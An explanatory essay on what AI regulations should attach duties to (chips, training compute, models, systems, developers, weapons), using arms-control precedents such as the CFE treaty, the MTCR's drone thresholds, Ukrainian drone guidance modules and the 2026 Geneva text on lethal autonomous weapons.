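# Choosing what AI rules regulate: platforms, weapons, systems, models, compute and developers

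## What a regulated unit is, and how to judge one

AI regulation is the body of laws, treaties and administrative rules that governments apply to artificial intelligence and to the people who build or use it. The regulated unit of a rule is the thing its duties attach to. Traffic laws cover motor vehicles, which are easy to identify. AI has no equally obvious unit. A legislature can write a rule for the chip that does the arithmetic, the program that runs on the chip, the finished product, one use of that product, or the company behind it.

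The word "AI" is too imprecise to specify what a law regulates. Lawmakers in US states introduced over 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, according to *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer from the legal research institute LawAI. The media described them all as AI legislation, though some dealt with deepfakes, some with biased decision-making software and some with rogue AI systems. Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, compared existing definitions of AI with requirements he drew from European and American law, and found the definitions far too broad and too vague. A law that defined AI as a machine that achieves goals in the world would cover a program that plays board games but not a driverless car that cannot reliably identify pedestrians, because the car does not achieve its goal.

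The unit is one part of a rule, and it helps to keep it separate from the others. A law might require a company to test any AI model trained with more than a set amount of computing power before releasing it. The unit is the model, and the amount of computing power determines which models are covered. The duty is testing, the company must comply, and the deadline is release. A legislator could move the deadline to the start of training without changing the unit. An objection that the tests cost too much concerns the duty, so a better definition of "model" would not resolve it. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, rely on this separation. They want the size of a company's AI spending to determine whether a law applies, but they still allow some duties in that law to concern particular models.

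### From the chip to the developer

An AI product comes from a chain of production, and a rule can apply at any point along it. OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, is a familiar example for most of these points.

- The chip is the processor that does the calculations. ChatGPT runs on specialised relatives of the graphics card in a gaming computer.
- The data centre is the building that holds the chips, often thousands of them. Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out space on theirs, so a company can train a model without owning a single processor.
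- The training run is the long computation that produces a model, such as the one from which OpenAI obtained GPT-3.5.
- The model is the result of that run. GPT-3.5 is a model.
- The system is the working product, in this case ChatGPT with its chat window, its filters and its user accounts.
- The use is what somebody does with the system. An employer might ask ChatGPT to sort job applications.
- The weapon is where the chatbot stops being a good example. A small drone that carries explosives and finds its target with image-recognition software will do instead. A rule may cover the whole combination or only the platform, meaning the aircraft, ship or drone that does the carrying.
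- The developer is the company that trains the model, here OpenAI.

LawAI divides the chain differently, and includes the suppliers of training data and the online marketplaces where an AI program's output can lead to a delivery of chemicals. One firm can also fill several roles in the chain. Google rents out computing power, supplies data through YouTube, trains models and sells products built on them, so rules with four different units could all apply to it.

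Two pairs of terms in this chain need more care because much law now depends on them. An AI model is the trained program. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) proposes a working definition in which a model consists of its trained parameters (the numbers adjusted in training) and its architecture (the arrangement of calculations that use those numbers). An AI system is a model plus other components, including at least an interface for inputs and outputs. Legal texts have defined systems much more firmly than models. The same review collected 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms, and 43 of "AI model".

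Courts and regulators have already dealt with cases where the difference between a model and the service built on it mattered. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority barred ChatGPT from the country over the personal data that OpenAI had used to train GPT-3.5. The service came back after OpenAI added disclosures. Sun and colleagues point out that this remedy applied only to the service, while the data may already have been embedded in the model. In China, a court convicted the developers of the app AlienChat of producing obscene material. It held them at fault, rather than the maker of the underlying model, because components of the app had elicited the material.

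The second pair is training compute and inference compute, where "compute" means computing power. Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model. It is usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* compares this total to the distance a car has travelled, and the number of operations a chip performs per second to the car's speed. A slow cluster running for a year can perform as many operations in total as a fast one running for a month. Inference compute is the number of operations used each time the trained model runs, for instance to answer one question. A single answer takes far less compute than training, but answers for hundreds of millions of users can add up to much more. The developer controls training compute, which is fixed before anyone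 else uses the model, whereas inference compute depends on how the model is run afterwards, and some models perform better with more of it.

### One model in many machines

Inspecting a torpedo or a bread oven reveals most of what it can do, but inspecting a machine that runs a general model reveals much less. Suppose three customers license the same model. A shop uses it to chat with customers, a bank uses it to read loan applications and flag the doubtful ones, and a drone maker uses it to turn camera images and an operator's spoken orders into flight instructions. The model's parameters are identical in all three cases, but each customer wrote different instructions and connected the model to different equipment, which might be a customer database or a warhead. A software update could also give the drone a new ability overnight without changing its appearance.

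LawAI likens a model to an electric motor, whose safety depends on what it drives. The comparison fits the bank and the drone but is slightly overstated, because a general model, unlike a motor, brings a wide range of abilities into every product. The shop's chatbot has the model's detailed knowledge of virology even if the shop has no use for it. That is one reason to regulate the model as well as its uses. *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a 2025 study of British AI policy, gives another. It expects many applications to rely on a small set of systems from a handful of companies, so a fault in one system could affect many of them at once.

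Inspectors can now learn less than they used to even from examining the model. Ball and Ramakrishnan observe that powerful systems now combine several models with other software, and that the systems' abilities and risks come partly from this software and from the compute used to run them. Capability first shifted from the machine to the program, and some of it is now shifting to how people assemble and run the program.

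### Evasion, blind spots and overreach

A definition can fail in three ways, and one example shows them all. Suppose a town worries about people getting trapped in restaurant fires and requires a fire inspection for any dining room with fifty or more seats.

Evasion means rearranging a product, a training process or a company so that it falls outside a rule while the risk stays the same. Suppose a town inspects venues with fifty or more seats. An owner who has sixty guests a night removes eleven chairs, adds a bar where the remaining guests can stand, and registers forty-nine seats. He avoids inspection, but the room is as crowded and dangerous as before. If he served only forty-nine guests, he would also avoid inspection, but this would not be evasion because the risk would fall with the number of guests.

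A nightclub down the street has three hundred dancers and no seats, and its owner has never heard of the rule. The nightclub is a blind spot, a risk that lies outside the regulated unit even though nobody has tried to evade the rule. The opposite mistake is overreach, where a definition catches harmless cases, such as a garden café with eighty chairs on an open lawn that now has to pay for an inspection of its fire exits. Schuett uses the legal terms "under-inclusive" for a definition that leaves out cases it should cover and "over-inclusive" for one that includes cases that don't need regulation.

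These problems need different fixes, and fixing one can make another worse. The town could count guests instead of seats, which would cover the owner's bar and the nightclub but wouldn't help the café. It could lower the threshold to twenty seats, which would make evasion harder but also cover dozens of harmless tea rooms. Or it could exempt outdoor seating, but a restaurant might then roof over its terrace and still claim the exemption.

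### Four questions to ask of any unit

Four questions bring these failures out, and they apply equally to a chip, a weapon and a company:

1. Can an official recognise the unit before harm occurs?
2. Does the unit track the risk?
3. How cheaply can someone rearrange their way out?
4. Does the duty fall on someone able to meet it?

Recognising a regulated unit early matters most when the harm is irreversible, as with a death or a stolen election. Physical units are easier to recognise early than harmful uses, which often come to light only after the fact. The largest training runs need thousands of specialised chips in buildings that draw enormous amounts of power, and some of those buildings are visible in satellite images. Developers can also estimate training compute before a run begins. The textbook of CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, favours regulating core inputs such as data and compute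 because such rules can shape development before the risks materialise.

Physical units track risk poorly. LawAI notes that limits on advanced chips constrain medical research and climate modelling just as much as weapons development. Units closer to the use of AI track risk better but are harder to recognise early. How much this matters depends on the harm. Sexual images of children are harmful whoever makes them and for whatever purpose, so a rule can apply early, whatever the context. But whether a fabricated speech by a politician is disinformation or satire depends on how it circulates and who receives it. A unit also doesn't have to track risk perfectly. Ball and Ramakrishnan, who criticise compute thresholds, accept that the law uses proxies all the time. They object that compute is becoming a weaker proxy as developers find other routes to capability.

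Companies have more reason to avoid a rule when complying with it is a greater burden. Hardly any company would redesign a product to avoid filling in a form, but many would consider it to avoid needing a licence. Some regulated units are also harder to avoid than others, whatever the rule requires. A single company, ASML of the Netherlands, supplies all the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that the leading chip factories use, and a buyer who wants to do without them faces years of work. If a rule depends on how a product is described, a company can reword the description in an afternoon. Training compute probably falls between the two. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that developers may have an incentive to keep models just below a threshold, and that disputes over what to include in the count give them room to do it.

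On the last question, tort law (the law of compensation for harm) has a useful principle that liability should go to the "least-cost avoider", the party that can prevent the harm most cheaply and effectively. That party can be hard to identify. Suppose a chatbot produces plausible but false medical advice and a user follows it. The developer could have trained the model to be more cautious, the company that built the app could have added a warning, and the user could have asked a doctor. LawAI, which gives this example, concedes that reasonable people will disagree about which of these would have been cheapest.

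Choosing a unit is hard partly because developers have more control over a model, while their customers know what they are using it for. Developers can adjust the training data or teach a model to refuse harmful requests, and *From Turing to Tomorrow* stresses that their customers can do neither. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) warns that a law regulating only the makers of general-purpose technology could leave out specialists who build something dangerous on top of it, while a law regulating only individual application builders may miss the firms with the most influence over the technology's direction. This is a fairly strong argument for using more than one unit, as many fields of law already do when they regulate a product at several stages of its life.

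### The main regimes

Three bodies of rules, one of them still under negotiation, supply most of the material for comparing units.

The Geneva talks concern lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), broadly weapons that can select and attack targets without an operator's intervention. Their expert group adopted a text by consensus on 4 September 2026, its chair told delegates preparing the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. In November the member states, any one of which can block an agreement, extended the talks to 2028 without committing to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

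The EU AI Act regulates two units, AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose AI models by their capabilities. Amendments made in 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems, so the Act takes full effect only in August 2028, according to the European Parliament research service's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

Some laws and proposals use training compute as a trigger, imposing extra duties such as reporting or evaluation when a model takes more than a set number of operations to train. President Biden introduced the first such rule in an executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked when he returned to office. The EU AI Act contains another.

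Two alternatives compete with these regimes, one based on chips and the other on companies. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips since 2022. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts three states, California, New York and Illinois, that have enacted oversight laws for frontier AI, built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California's law, passed in 2025, places its duties on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. The state is still deciding how to implement the law, and in *Trust but Verify* (2026), Singer, Bateman and colleagues expect those decisions to affect AI governance well beyond California.

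## Regulating platforms: rules that count or measure machines

Decades before anyone wrote rules for AI, arms-control negotiators had to choose what to regulate. They usually chose machines that an official could see and measure.

### Counting tanks in Europe

Twenty-two states signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe in 1990. It limited the heavy equipment that NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, could keep between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains. The limits were meant to make a surprise attack or a large offensive harder for either bloc, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (2022). Each bloc could have 20,000 battle tanks, 30,000 armoured combat vehicles, 20,000 pieces of artillery, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters.

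The treaty text, hosted online by the Federation of American Scientists, first defines a battle tank in loose phrases such as "heavy firepower" and then gives numbers. A tank runs on tracks, weighs at least 16.5 tonnes unladen, and has a gun of at least 75 millimetres calibre that can turn through a full circle. "Unladen weight" is defined to exclude fuel, ammunition, snorkels and the crew's personal kit, which avoids disputes over how much a tank was carrying when it was assessed.

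The drafters also tried to prevent evasion. A state might have put a tank's gun and armour on wheels, so the treaty counts new wheeled vehicles as tanks if they meet the other criteria. A state might also have claimed that some of its troop carriers were command vehicles or workshops. The treaty uses the term "look-alikes" for vehicles that share a troop carrier's chassis and appearance but have no room for an infantry squad. Look-alikes fell outside the limits, but states had to report them, and inspectors could have the hatches opened to check that a squad would not fit.

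Under the treaty's *Protocol on Inspection*, a team of up to nine people could arrive at 36 hours' notice with cameras, binoculars and tape measures. They could examine equipment only as much as needed to confirm its number and type. The host could cover sensitive items and refuse to open any container less than two metres long, wide or high, because no tank would fit inside. Much of the appeal of physical features was that an inspector could settle most disputes by looking or measuring, and the host gave away few secrets, since an inspector who knows a gun's calibre learns little about the quality of the electronics behind it.

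Helicopters were harder to classify because two of almost the same shape could belong to different categories depending on their equipment. The treaty defines an attack helicopter as one that can fire guided weapons and has an integrated system for aiming them. The negotiators listed the existing types and let inspectors look inside certain helicopters that a state had declared to be outside the limit, which was practical for a short list of large aircraft.

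The number of armoured vehicles was a fairly good measure of the danger, because a large ground offensive in 1990 needed thousands of them and no army could build or hide that many quickly. The count left out training, supplies and leadership. Russia withdrew from the treaty in 2023, and the NATO members then suspended it.

### 300 kilometres and 500 kilograms

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) regulates exports by measuring machines rather than counting them. Seven countries founded it in 1987 to slow the spread of missiles that could carry nuclear weapons, and members later widened it to cover missiles that could carry chemical or biological weapons. Its 35 current members follow common guidelines voluntarily and implement them through national law, as the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025) explains.

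The guidelines sort goods into two categories. Category I includes complete rockets and unmanned aircraft that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. Governments should apply "a strong presumption to deny" such exports, whatever the buyer's purpose. Category II includes aircraft with the same range but a smaller payload, along with many components, which governments have more freedom to approve. A drone that carries 200 kilograms for 400 kilometres is in Category II, while one that carries 1 kilogram for 30 kilometres normally falls outside both categories.

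Such a test suits export licensing because the official has to decide before the goods leave the country, and the exporter's own engineers know the answer. It is also fairly hard to evade. A manufacturer can design a missile to fly 290 kilometres and stay under the limit, but this gives up some of the capability that the rule was meant to restrict, unless the buyer can easily restore the missing range, perhaps with a larger fuel tank.

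The rule has always depended on more than range and payload. Under the guidelines, governments should also consider the buyer's missile programme and the risk of resale. A "catch-all" control lets governments restrict unlisted goods if they suspect that someone will use them to deliver nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. The members have always excluded manned aircraft, even those, such as the F-16 fighter, that easily exceed both limits.

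### Large drones in a missile category

By the 2010s the Category I definition covered aircraft that few people would call missiles. The American MQ-9 Reaper is a slow, propeller-driven drone that takes off from a runway, watches an area for hours, sometimes fires a weapon and flies home. It fell in the same category as a ballistic missile because it has no pilot on board and can carry enough weight far enough.

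In March 2018 the United States proposed to the other members that drones slower than 800 kilometres per hour move into Category II. The speed limit was meant to keep cruise missiles out of that category. The regime works by consensus, and the members did not reach one in two years of meetings. In July 2020 the Trump administration made the change alone. It said that the "strong presumption" against exporting Category I drones could be overcome for those below the speed limit, and that it would treat them as Category II.

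*The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports* (Ford 2020) gives the official justification. Christopher Ford was the State Department official responsible for the policy, so his paper is advocacy, but it usefully explains how a hardware definition becomes outdated. He argued that even a wise standard can do damage over time if it is "based upon fixed technological parameters". The 1987 figures had come to overreach by including drones that posed no serious nuclear threat. He also complained that countries outside the regime, above all China, were selling large drones to customers its members turned away. That problem comes from the regime's membership and would arise even under a perfect definition, as Ford partly conceded when he noted that refusing to sell truly dangerous systems also leaves a market open to others.

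The new speed limit was itself a fixed technological parameter. It was reasonable, because a slow aircraft is easier to shoot down, but the Congressional Research Service called its effect on the spread of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons unclear. The immediate effect looked small, since the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Change to the License Review Policy for Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2021), which put the policy into the Commerce Department's export rules, predicted about twenty additional licence applications a year.

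In September 2025 the State Department went further and announced that it would review drone exports much as it reviews exports of manned fighter aircraft. *US reinterprets arms control pact to ease military drone exports* (Stone and Catchpole, 2025) reported that this opened the way for a sale of more than 100 MQ-9s to Saudi Arabia. The motive was openly commercial. An American official told Reuters that the policy would make the country "the premier drone provider instead of ceding that space to Turkey and China" (also quoted in *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales*, Kuramitsu, 2025).

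The 300 km and 500 kg figures are still in the regime's documents. The United States had twice changed how it treated the MQ-9, first as a less sensitive drone and then as something like a fighter, although the aircraft's range and payload stayed on the same side of those thresholds. Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, had warned in 2018 that loosening the rules for drones could legitimise loosening them for ballistic missiles with conventional warheads, since armies increasingly use those in ordinary war too. His worry is fair, because if governments may move a machine out of its category once it becomes common and useful, its measurements no longer do much to determine how it is regulated.

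### Autonomy as an add-on

The MQ-9 posed a problem because a familiar kind of machine had spread to new uses. Software creates a different problem, because it can change what a machine does without changing any measured feature.

The clearest cases come from Ukraine and involve first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers through an onboard camera, usually to crash an explosive into a target. Russian jamming often cuts the radio link in the last seconds, and a manually flown drone then misses. A Ukrainian company, The Fourth Law, sells a guidance module called TFL-1 to solve this. The pilot finds a target and selects it on the screen from up to a kilometre away. Image-recognition software then tracks the target and steers the drone into it, even if the link fails.

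In September 2025 the drone maker Vyriy started mass production of its Vyriy-10 with the module fitted. Hubina (2025), in *Two Ukrainian companies launch mass production of autonomous drones*, gives the drone's price as 18,500 hryvnias, then about $448. The chief executive of The Fourth Law (TFL) said the module added 10 percent to the cost and made strikes two to four times as effective. If he is right, the cost of each successful strike falls by roughly 45 to 70 percent. Those claims come from the seller, but the module's low price is easier to confirm, since RBC-Ukraine puts it between $50 and $100. By July 2026 Ukrainian factories were making tens of thousands of drones with TFL modules every month, according to a report cited by DroneXL (2026).

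Auterion, a company with American and European roots, sells a more expensive equivalent called Skynode S, a small onboard computer with its own software. In 2025 the Pentagon agreed to buy 33,000 kits for Ukraine for $50 million, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Euromaidan Press. Each kit costs about $1,500, several times the price of a cheap drone. In July 2026 Auterion and the Ukrainian manufacturer Skyfall began delivering 50,000 Shrike drones with Skynode S already installed. *Skyfall and Auterion delivering Shrike UAVs with Skynode S autonomy to Ukraine* (Rozouvan, 2026) quotes an Auterion representative as saying that Skynode S turns a manually flown drone into a "precision guided and software defined weapon".

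This autonomy is still modest, because a person chooses every target. The Kyiv Independent compares the software to the focus tracking in a good camera. But The Fourth Law has published a five-stage plan that, according to UNITED24 Media, ends with drones that take off, land and swarm by themselves. A rule that counts airframes or measures how far they fly would treat drones at every stage of that plan the same.

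### What an inspector could see

No treaty provides for inspections of these drones, so we can only infer what an inspector would find from how the drones work. An inspector comparing two Vyriy-10s, one with the module and one without, could measure both frames, weigh the batteries and explosives, and estimate the range. Both drones would have a camera, because even a manually flown FPV drone needs one. On closer inspection, she might find an extra circuit board in one of them and recognise it as a TFL-1.

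An inspector couldn't tell from the module's circuit board which functions were active. The module has a manual mode as well as automatic ones, and its maker advertises "over-the-air updates", according to Startup Reporter's *Ukrainian Defence Tech Startup The Fourth Law Raises Funding*. She could ask for a test flight and have someone cut the radio link to see whether the drone carries on. If it does, it has some autonomy, but if it drops to the ground, the test shows only that the function was off at the time. Reading the software would tell her more, but few armies would hand over the code that protects their drones from jamming, and they could install another version after she left. The tank inspectors of 1990 had an easier job, partly because a tank's calibre couldn't be changed quickly or remotely.

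Sellers are also separating the platform from its control system. Mukhina (2026) reports in *About $150 for airframe, about $875 for finished glider* that the Ukrainian firm BlueBird Tech offers a bare airframe from about $150 and a finished glider for about $875, and lets military units choose their own electronics. A border official who inspects the bare airframe would therefore find no autonomous system.

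One response is to regulate parts as well as whole aircraft. The missile regime already lists guidance sets for large missiles. China's revised export rules, in force since 18 November 2026, require a licence for autopilots "specially designed" for unmanned aircraft, along with certain engines and whole aircraft, according to Xinhua's *China optimizes, adjusts export control measures for some drone-related items* (2026). Autopilots contribute more directly to the new capability than wings do. But a manufacturer could avoid the "specially designed" test by running guidance software on a general-purpose computer board. The engine rules have the usual problem with thresholds. They apply above 16 kilowatts of power or 400 newtons of thrust, and UNITED24 Media's *China Restricts Drone Component Exports* reports that they left key parts of Russia's Geran attack drones unaffected.

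### How far hardware limits the damage

A defender of platform rules can answer that software doesn't make a warhead heavier. The Kolibri 10 Advance, another drone with the TFL-1, carries one to four kilograms of explosive and flies 15 to 30 kilometres with it. Better guidance won't let it flatten a city block or reach a capital 500 kilometres away. On this view, regulators should worry less about code and keep limiting range, payload and munitions, because they can check these but not code.

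This is largely right for the harms that the missile regime was built to prevent. A crude nuclear weapon is far too heavy for an FPV drone, and no update will change that. The argument also holds where defenders can keep people and valuable equipment out of range, although the range is growing. Amir (2026), in *Price of record-breaking Ukraine AI FPV drone slashed to $500*, describes a drone with AI guidance that reportedly hit targets 110 kilometres away, still well short of 300 kilometres.

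The case for regulating payload is much weaker when a small explosion in the right place is enough. In July 2026 a $400 FPV drone destroyed a Russian attack helicopter worth $19 million (Chiu 2026, *Ukraine Kills Russia's $19M Mi-28 Helicopter With $400 FPV Drone*). Payload limits the size of the blast, but the loss depends on what the drone hits, and better guidance makes it more likely to hit the right place. Chemical and biological agents are another exception, since a few kilograms of some of them could do great harm. China's new rules therefore also cover drones with large spraying systems (Chen 2026, *China updates UAV export controls covering 3-hour endurance*).

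A payload limit on each drone caps the total damage only if something also caps the number of drones. If 250 small drones carry two kilograms each, their combined payload is 500 kilograms, enough to put a single long-range drone in Category I. At the 2025 price of a Vyriy-10, they would cost about $112,000. They would do less damage to a bunker than one large bomb, but they could attack 250 separate vehicles. Until recently, an attack of that size also needed many skilled pilots. Guidance software reduces the skill each pilot needs, and the later stages of The Fourth Law's plan would reduce the number of pilots. Counting drones would be far harder than counting tanks, because most would fit in the containers that the inspectors of 1990 had no right to open.

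A limit on explosives also does not regulate who chooses the target. A one-kilogram warhead is enough to kill a civilian whom the software has misidentified as a soldier. The delegates in Geneva have therefore tried to define autonomous weapons by what they do.

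## Regulating weapons by what they can do: the Geneva text

The delegates in Geneva meet under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 member states that restricts weapons that injure people excessively or harm soldiers and civilians indiscriminately. Its detailed rules are in separate protocols on weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, each binding only the states that join it. The 1995 laser protocol banned a weapon before any army had used it in battle, so it is the obvious precedent for autonomous weapons.

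The members decide by consensus, so one government can keep a sentence out of a text, and a vague phrase often marks a place where two governments wanted opposite things.

The members first agreed to discuss autonomous weapons in 2013, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, and later assigned the subject to a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). Despite its name, the group consists of state delegations, with the Red Cross and campaigners as observers. In 2023 the members asked it to write the "elements of an instrument" without deciding whether the instrument would be a treaty. Robert in den Bosch, a Dutch ambassador, chaired thirty days of formal meetings over three years and kept revising a draft known as the rolling text.

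The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) is a transcript of the debate on 31 August, the first day of the final session. Speech-recognition software produced this transcript and those of the following days, and none is an official record. They are a good guide to what each delegation wanted but less reliable for its exact words.

### Paragraph 25

The September 2026 elements describe their subject in paragraph 25, which the legal scholar Aurel Sari examines in EJIL:Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). A lethal autonomous weapon system has four features:

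- It is "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together".
- It is "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target".
- It can do this "in a way that results in loss of life".
- It can do this "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

Three sub-paragraphs qualify the description. Sub-paragraph (a) deals with how much a person can decide in advance before a weapon stops counting as autonomous. Under (b), a weapon that can kill still counts when an army uses it only to destroy objects. Under (c), states may later change the description and add or remove types of weapon.

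The delegates called this description a "characterization" rather than a definition. Pakistan's delegate explained that it prohibits nothing by itself, because the prohibitions and restrictions come in later paragraphs. It still functions as a definition, since those paragraphs apply only to the weapons it covers.

### Weapons and components "operating together"

The December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), described a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and components. Several delegations disliked the phrase for different reasons. The United States wanted the text to make clear that the system as a whole, rather than any single component, identifies and attacks the target. Russia wanted to ensure that the text covered a system whose sensors, command post and launcher are in separate places.

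The compromise was "operating together". The chair told delegates that it meant the same as the old wording but avoided a term they interpreted differently. Sari doubts that the meaning is the same, and gives the example of a military weather station that supplies data to a missile battery. The battery can fire without the data, so the station is not functionally integrated with it, but the two could well be said to operate together. The new phrase is looser, which matters most for networks of sensors and targeting software.

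### "Capable of", whatever the purpose

The December draft covered a combination that "can" identify, select and engage a target. Changing this to "is capable of" settled little, because the two mean the same in ordinary English. A statement that the chair read out on the last day, before the group adopted the paragraph, did more to settle the meaning. According to the United Nations transcript of that meeting, he said that the description depends on what a system is capable of doing, not on the purpose it was designed for or its primary function. He added that the group had considered proposals based on purpose and had not adopted them.

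One of those proposals came from China, which wanted the text to describe these weapons as both designed to kill people and capable of it. Otherwise, China argued, the description might cover weapons that don't belong in the category. India also preferred "designed to" but would not insist on it. The chair replied that the phrase came from another of the convention's protocols and that he was not fond of it.

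India's delegate took him to mean the protocol on incendiary weapons, which covers munitions "primarily designed" to start fires or burn people. That test misses some weapons containing white phosphorus, which burns through flesh but which armies also use to make smoke. A shell designed mainly to produce a smokescreen falls outside the protocol even if it burns the people beneath it. India correctly pointed out that "designed to" is broader than "primarily designed to", but a manufacturer could still influence whether the rule applied, for example by describing a drone that hunts people as a surveillance aircraft with a self-defence function. Under a capability test, that description would not matter.

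The chair's statement is helpful evidence of what the group meant, but it isn't part of paragraph 25, so a government that dislikes the statement can argue that it agreed only to the paragraph's wording.

### Identifying, selecting and engaging

The Geneva text uses three verbs to define these weapons, while two other well-known definitions each use two. *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), from the International Committee of the Red Cross, describes autonomous weapons as those that "select and apply force to targets without human intervention". The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, last revised in 2023, covers weapons that can select and engage targets by themselves "once activated", with no "further intervention" from an operator.

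Adding "identify" narrows the text, because every verb is another condition that a weapon must meet. Italy's delegate read the text as requiring autonomy in all three functions, and France's said that it leaves out systems with autonomy in only part of the process. Suppose an analyst marks forty objects on a screen as enemy trucks, and the weapon then decides which of them to destroy and when. Its owner could argue that the text doesn't cover the weapon because a person identified the targets. The weapon would still fall under the Red Cross's wording, because it selects its targets and applies force to them.

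The extra verb might also exclude crude weapons from the definition. A pressure mine arguably selects the person who steps on it, but it hardly identifies anybody. Few delegations wanted to bring mines into these talks, since the convention already has a protocol on them, but the maker of a cheap drone that attacks anything warm could use the same reasoning to argue that the drone falls outside the definition. South Africa proposed "positively identify", to add certainty about targets before an attack. This would be a sensible safety requirement, but in a definition it could have excluded the weapons that are worst at distinguishing soldiers from civilians. The group did not adopt it.

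### Loss of life

Russia, the United States and India wanted the main sentence to refer to killing. Russia argued that the group's mandate concerned lethal weapons, and that a text without this reference would also cover attacks that only damaged infrastructure. France objected that the law of war does not define lethality. Switzerland strongly preferred the existing draft, which left the matter to sub-paragraph (b).

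The group both put "loss of life" in the main sentence and kept (b). According to the chair's statement, "is capable of" also applies to the manner of attack, so a weapon qualifies if it could kill, regardless of what it does in a particular attack. An autonomous gun that destroys an unmanned radar station counts, because it could have killed the crew of a manned one. A drone that can only catch other drones in a net probably doesn't count.

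Without the chair's reading, the words would be easier to exploit. A government could say its weapon engages vehicles and any deaths among the people inside are incidental. It could also wait for the results of an attack before deciding whether the weapon had been lethal, which would make the definition useless for reviewing weapons before they enter service.

### How much a person can decide in advance

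Every weapon involves human decisions at some stage, if only the decision to launch it. The Pentagon's definition deals with this through the words "once activated" and "further". The December draft's test was intervention by a human operator "in the execution of these tasks". An operator is a person who operates a platform or weapon system, as Sari (2026) notes in a separate paper on target selection. The adopted sentence has neither the Pentagon's wording nor the December draft's, so sub-paragraph (a) has to separate the decisions that matter from the ones that don't.

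In December that sub-paragraph only widened the definition. A weapon would still count as autonomous even if a person set the parameters of a target, such as "tanks". By August the chair's draft also excluded weapons when the people planning or carrying out an attack determined "the specific target or specific group of targets".

The dispute was over the word "group". Pakistan's delegate observed that armies usually define groups of targets by their characteristics. If "all tanks in this valley" were a specific group, the exclusion would cancel the rule that setting parameters is not enough, and the text would cover very little. The Red Cross had the same worry and suggested "group of specific targets". The chair kept his own word order, but on the last day he recorded an understanding that gave both of them most of what they wanted. It says that a group is something the attackers have picked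 out themselves, such as a particular formation, and that a weapon that chooses what to attack within a category remains covered.

Brazil wanted the exclusion to apply only if people chose the time and circumstances of the attack as well as the target. It accepted that the exclusion was meant for "fire-and-forget" missiles, which need no guidance from the crew after launch. These fly for a short time, so their operators have a fair idea of what will be at the target when the missile arrives. But a drone might search for one chosen target for hours or days while the situation on the ground changes. According to a Japanese news report on the adopted text, 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), the exclusion covers cases where people decide both the specific target and the timing, so Brazil seems to have got at least part of its amendment.

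The Pentagon handles the same cases with a second category, "semi-autonomous" weapons, which are intended to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. This clearly resembles the Geneva exclusion, but the word "intended" makes the American category depend partly on a weapon's purpose.

| Text | What the machine does | Must it be able to kill? | If a person picks the specific target |
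|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 draft | Identifies, selects and engages | Not stated in the main sentence | No express exclusion |
| September 2026 elements | Identifies, selects and engages | Yes | Excluded, if people also decide the timing |
| Directive 3000.09 | Selects and engages | No | Usually "semi-autonomous" |
| Red Cross | Selects and applies force | No | No express exclusion, though a person has arguably done the selecting |

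Between December and September, the exclusion and the reference to loss of life narrowed the text, and the words "operating together" probably widened it.

### Three cases

In the first example, a frigate's crew identifies an enemy destroyer on radar, decides to sink it and fires a homing missile. Near the end of its flight the missile switches on its own seeker, finds the ship and steers into it. Because the missile does some of the identifying itself, a lawyer could have argued for or against covering it under the December draft. The September text more clearly excludes it, because the crew chose one ship and the moment to attack it.

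But suppose the same crew fires the same missile towards a stretch of sea where it expects several warships, and lets the seeker choose among them. The exclusion no longer applies, because nobody has picked a specific ship. The main sentence concerns what a weapon can do, but the exclusion depends on how people use it in a particular attack. The same missile can therefore fall inside the definition in one attack and outside it in another, so an official who inspects it in a warehouse can't tell whether the definition covers it.

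The second case is a loitering munition, a small aircraft that circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives into it. Its crew loads images of an enemy's armoured vehicles, marks out a search area of a hundred square kilometres and launches it for two hours. This is close to what Pakistan's delegate called the paradigm case, and the text covers it because the crew specifies only a class of target, leaving the munition to select which vehicle to attack and when.

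In a harder case, a scout reports nine tanks on a road, and the crew sends the munition after that column. People have picked out the formation, so the exclusion seems to apply if they also settle the timing. But if the software recognises only the general shape of a tank, it is searching for a class of target and can't tell those nine from a tenth that joins them, or from a friendly tank a kilometre away. On the chair's reasoning the weapon should probably count as autonomous, though a government could easily claim otherwise, and an outsider would need to know how the software works to contradict it.

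The third case is a drone whose software can search for soldiers and attack them unaided. The unit that owns it has switched off this autonomous mode, and a pilot flies every mission by hand. The drone still fits the main sentence because it is capable of all three functions. Switching the mode off does not remove that capability, just as a safety catch does not make a rifle incapable of firing. But the exclusion applies because the pilot chooses the target and the moment of each attack.

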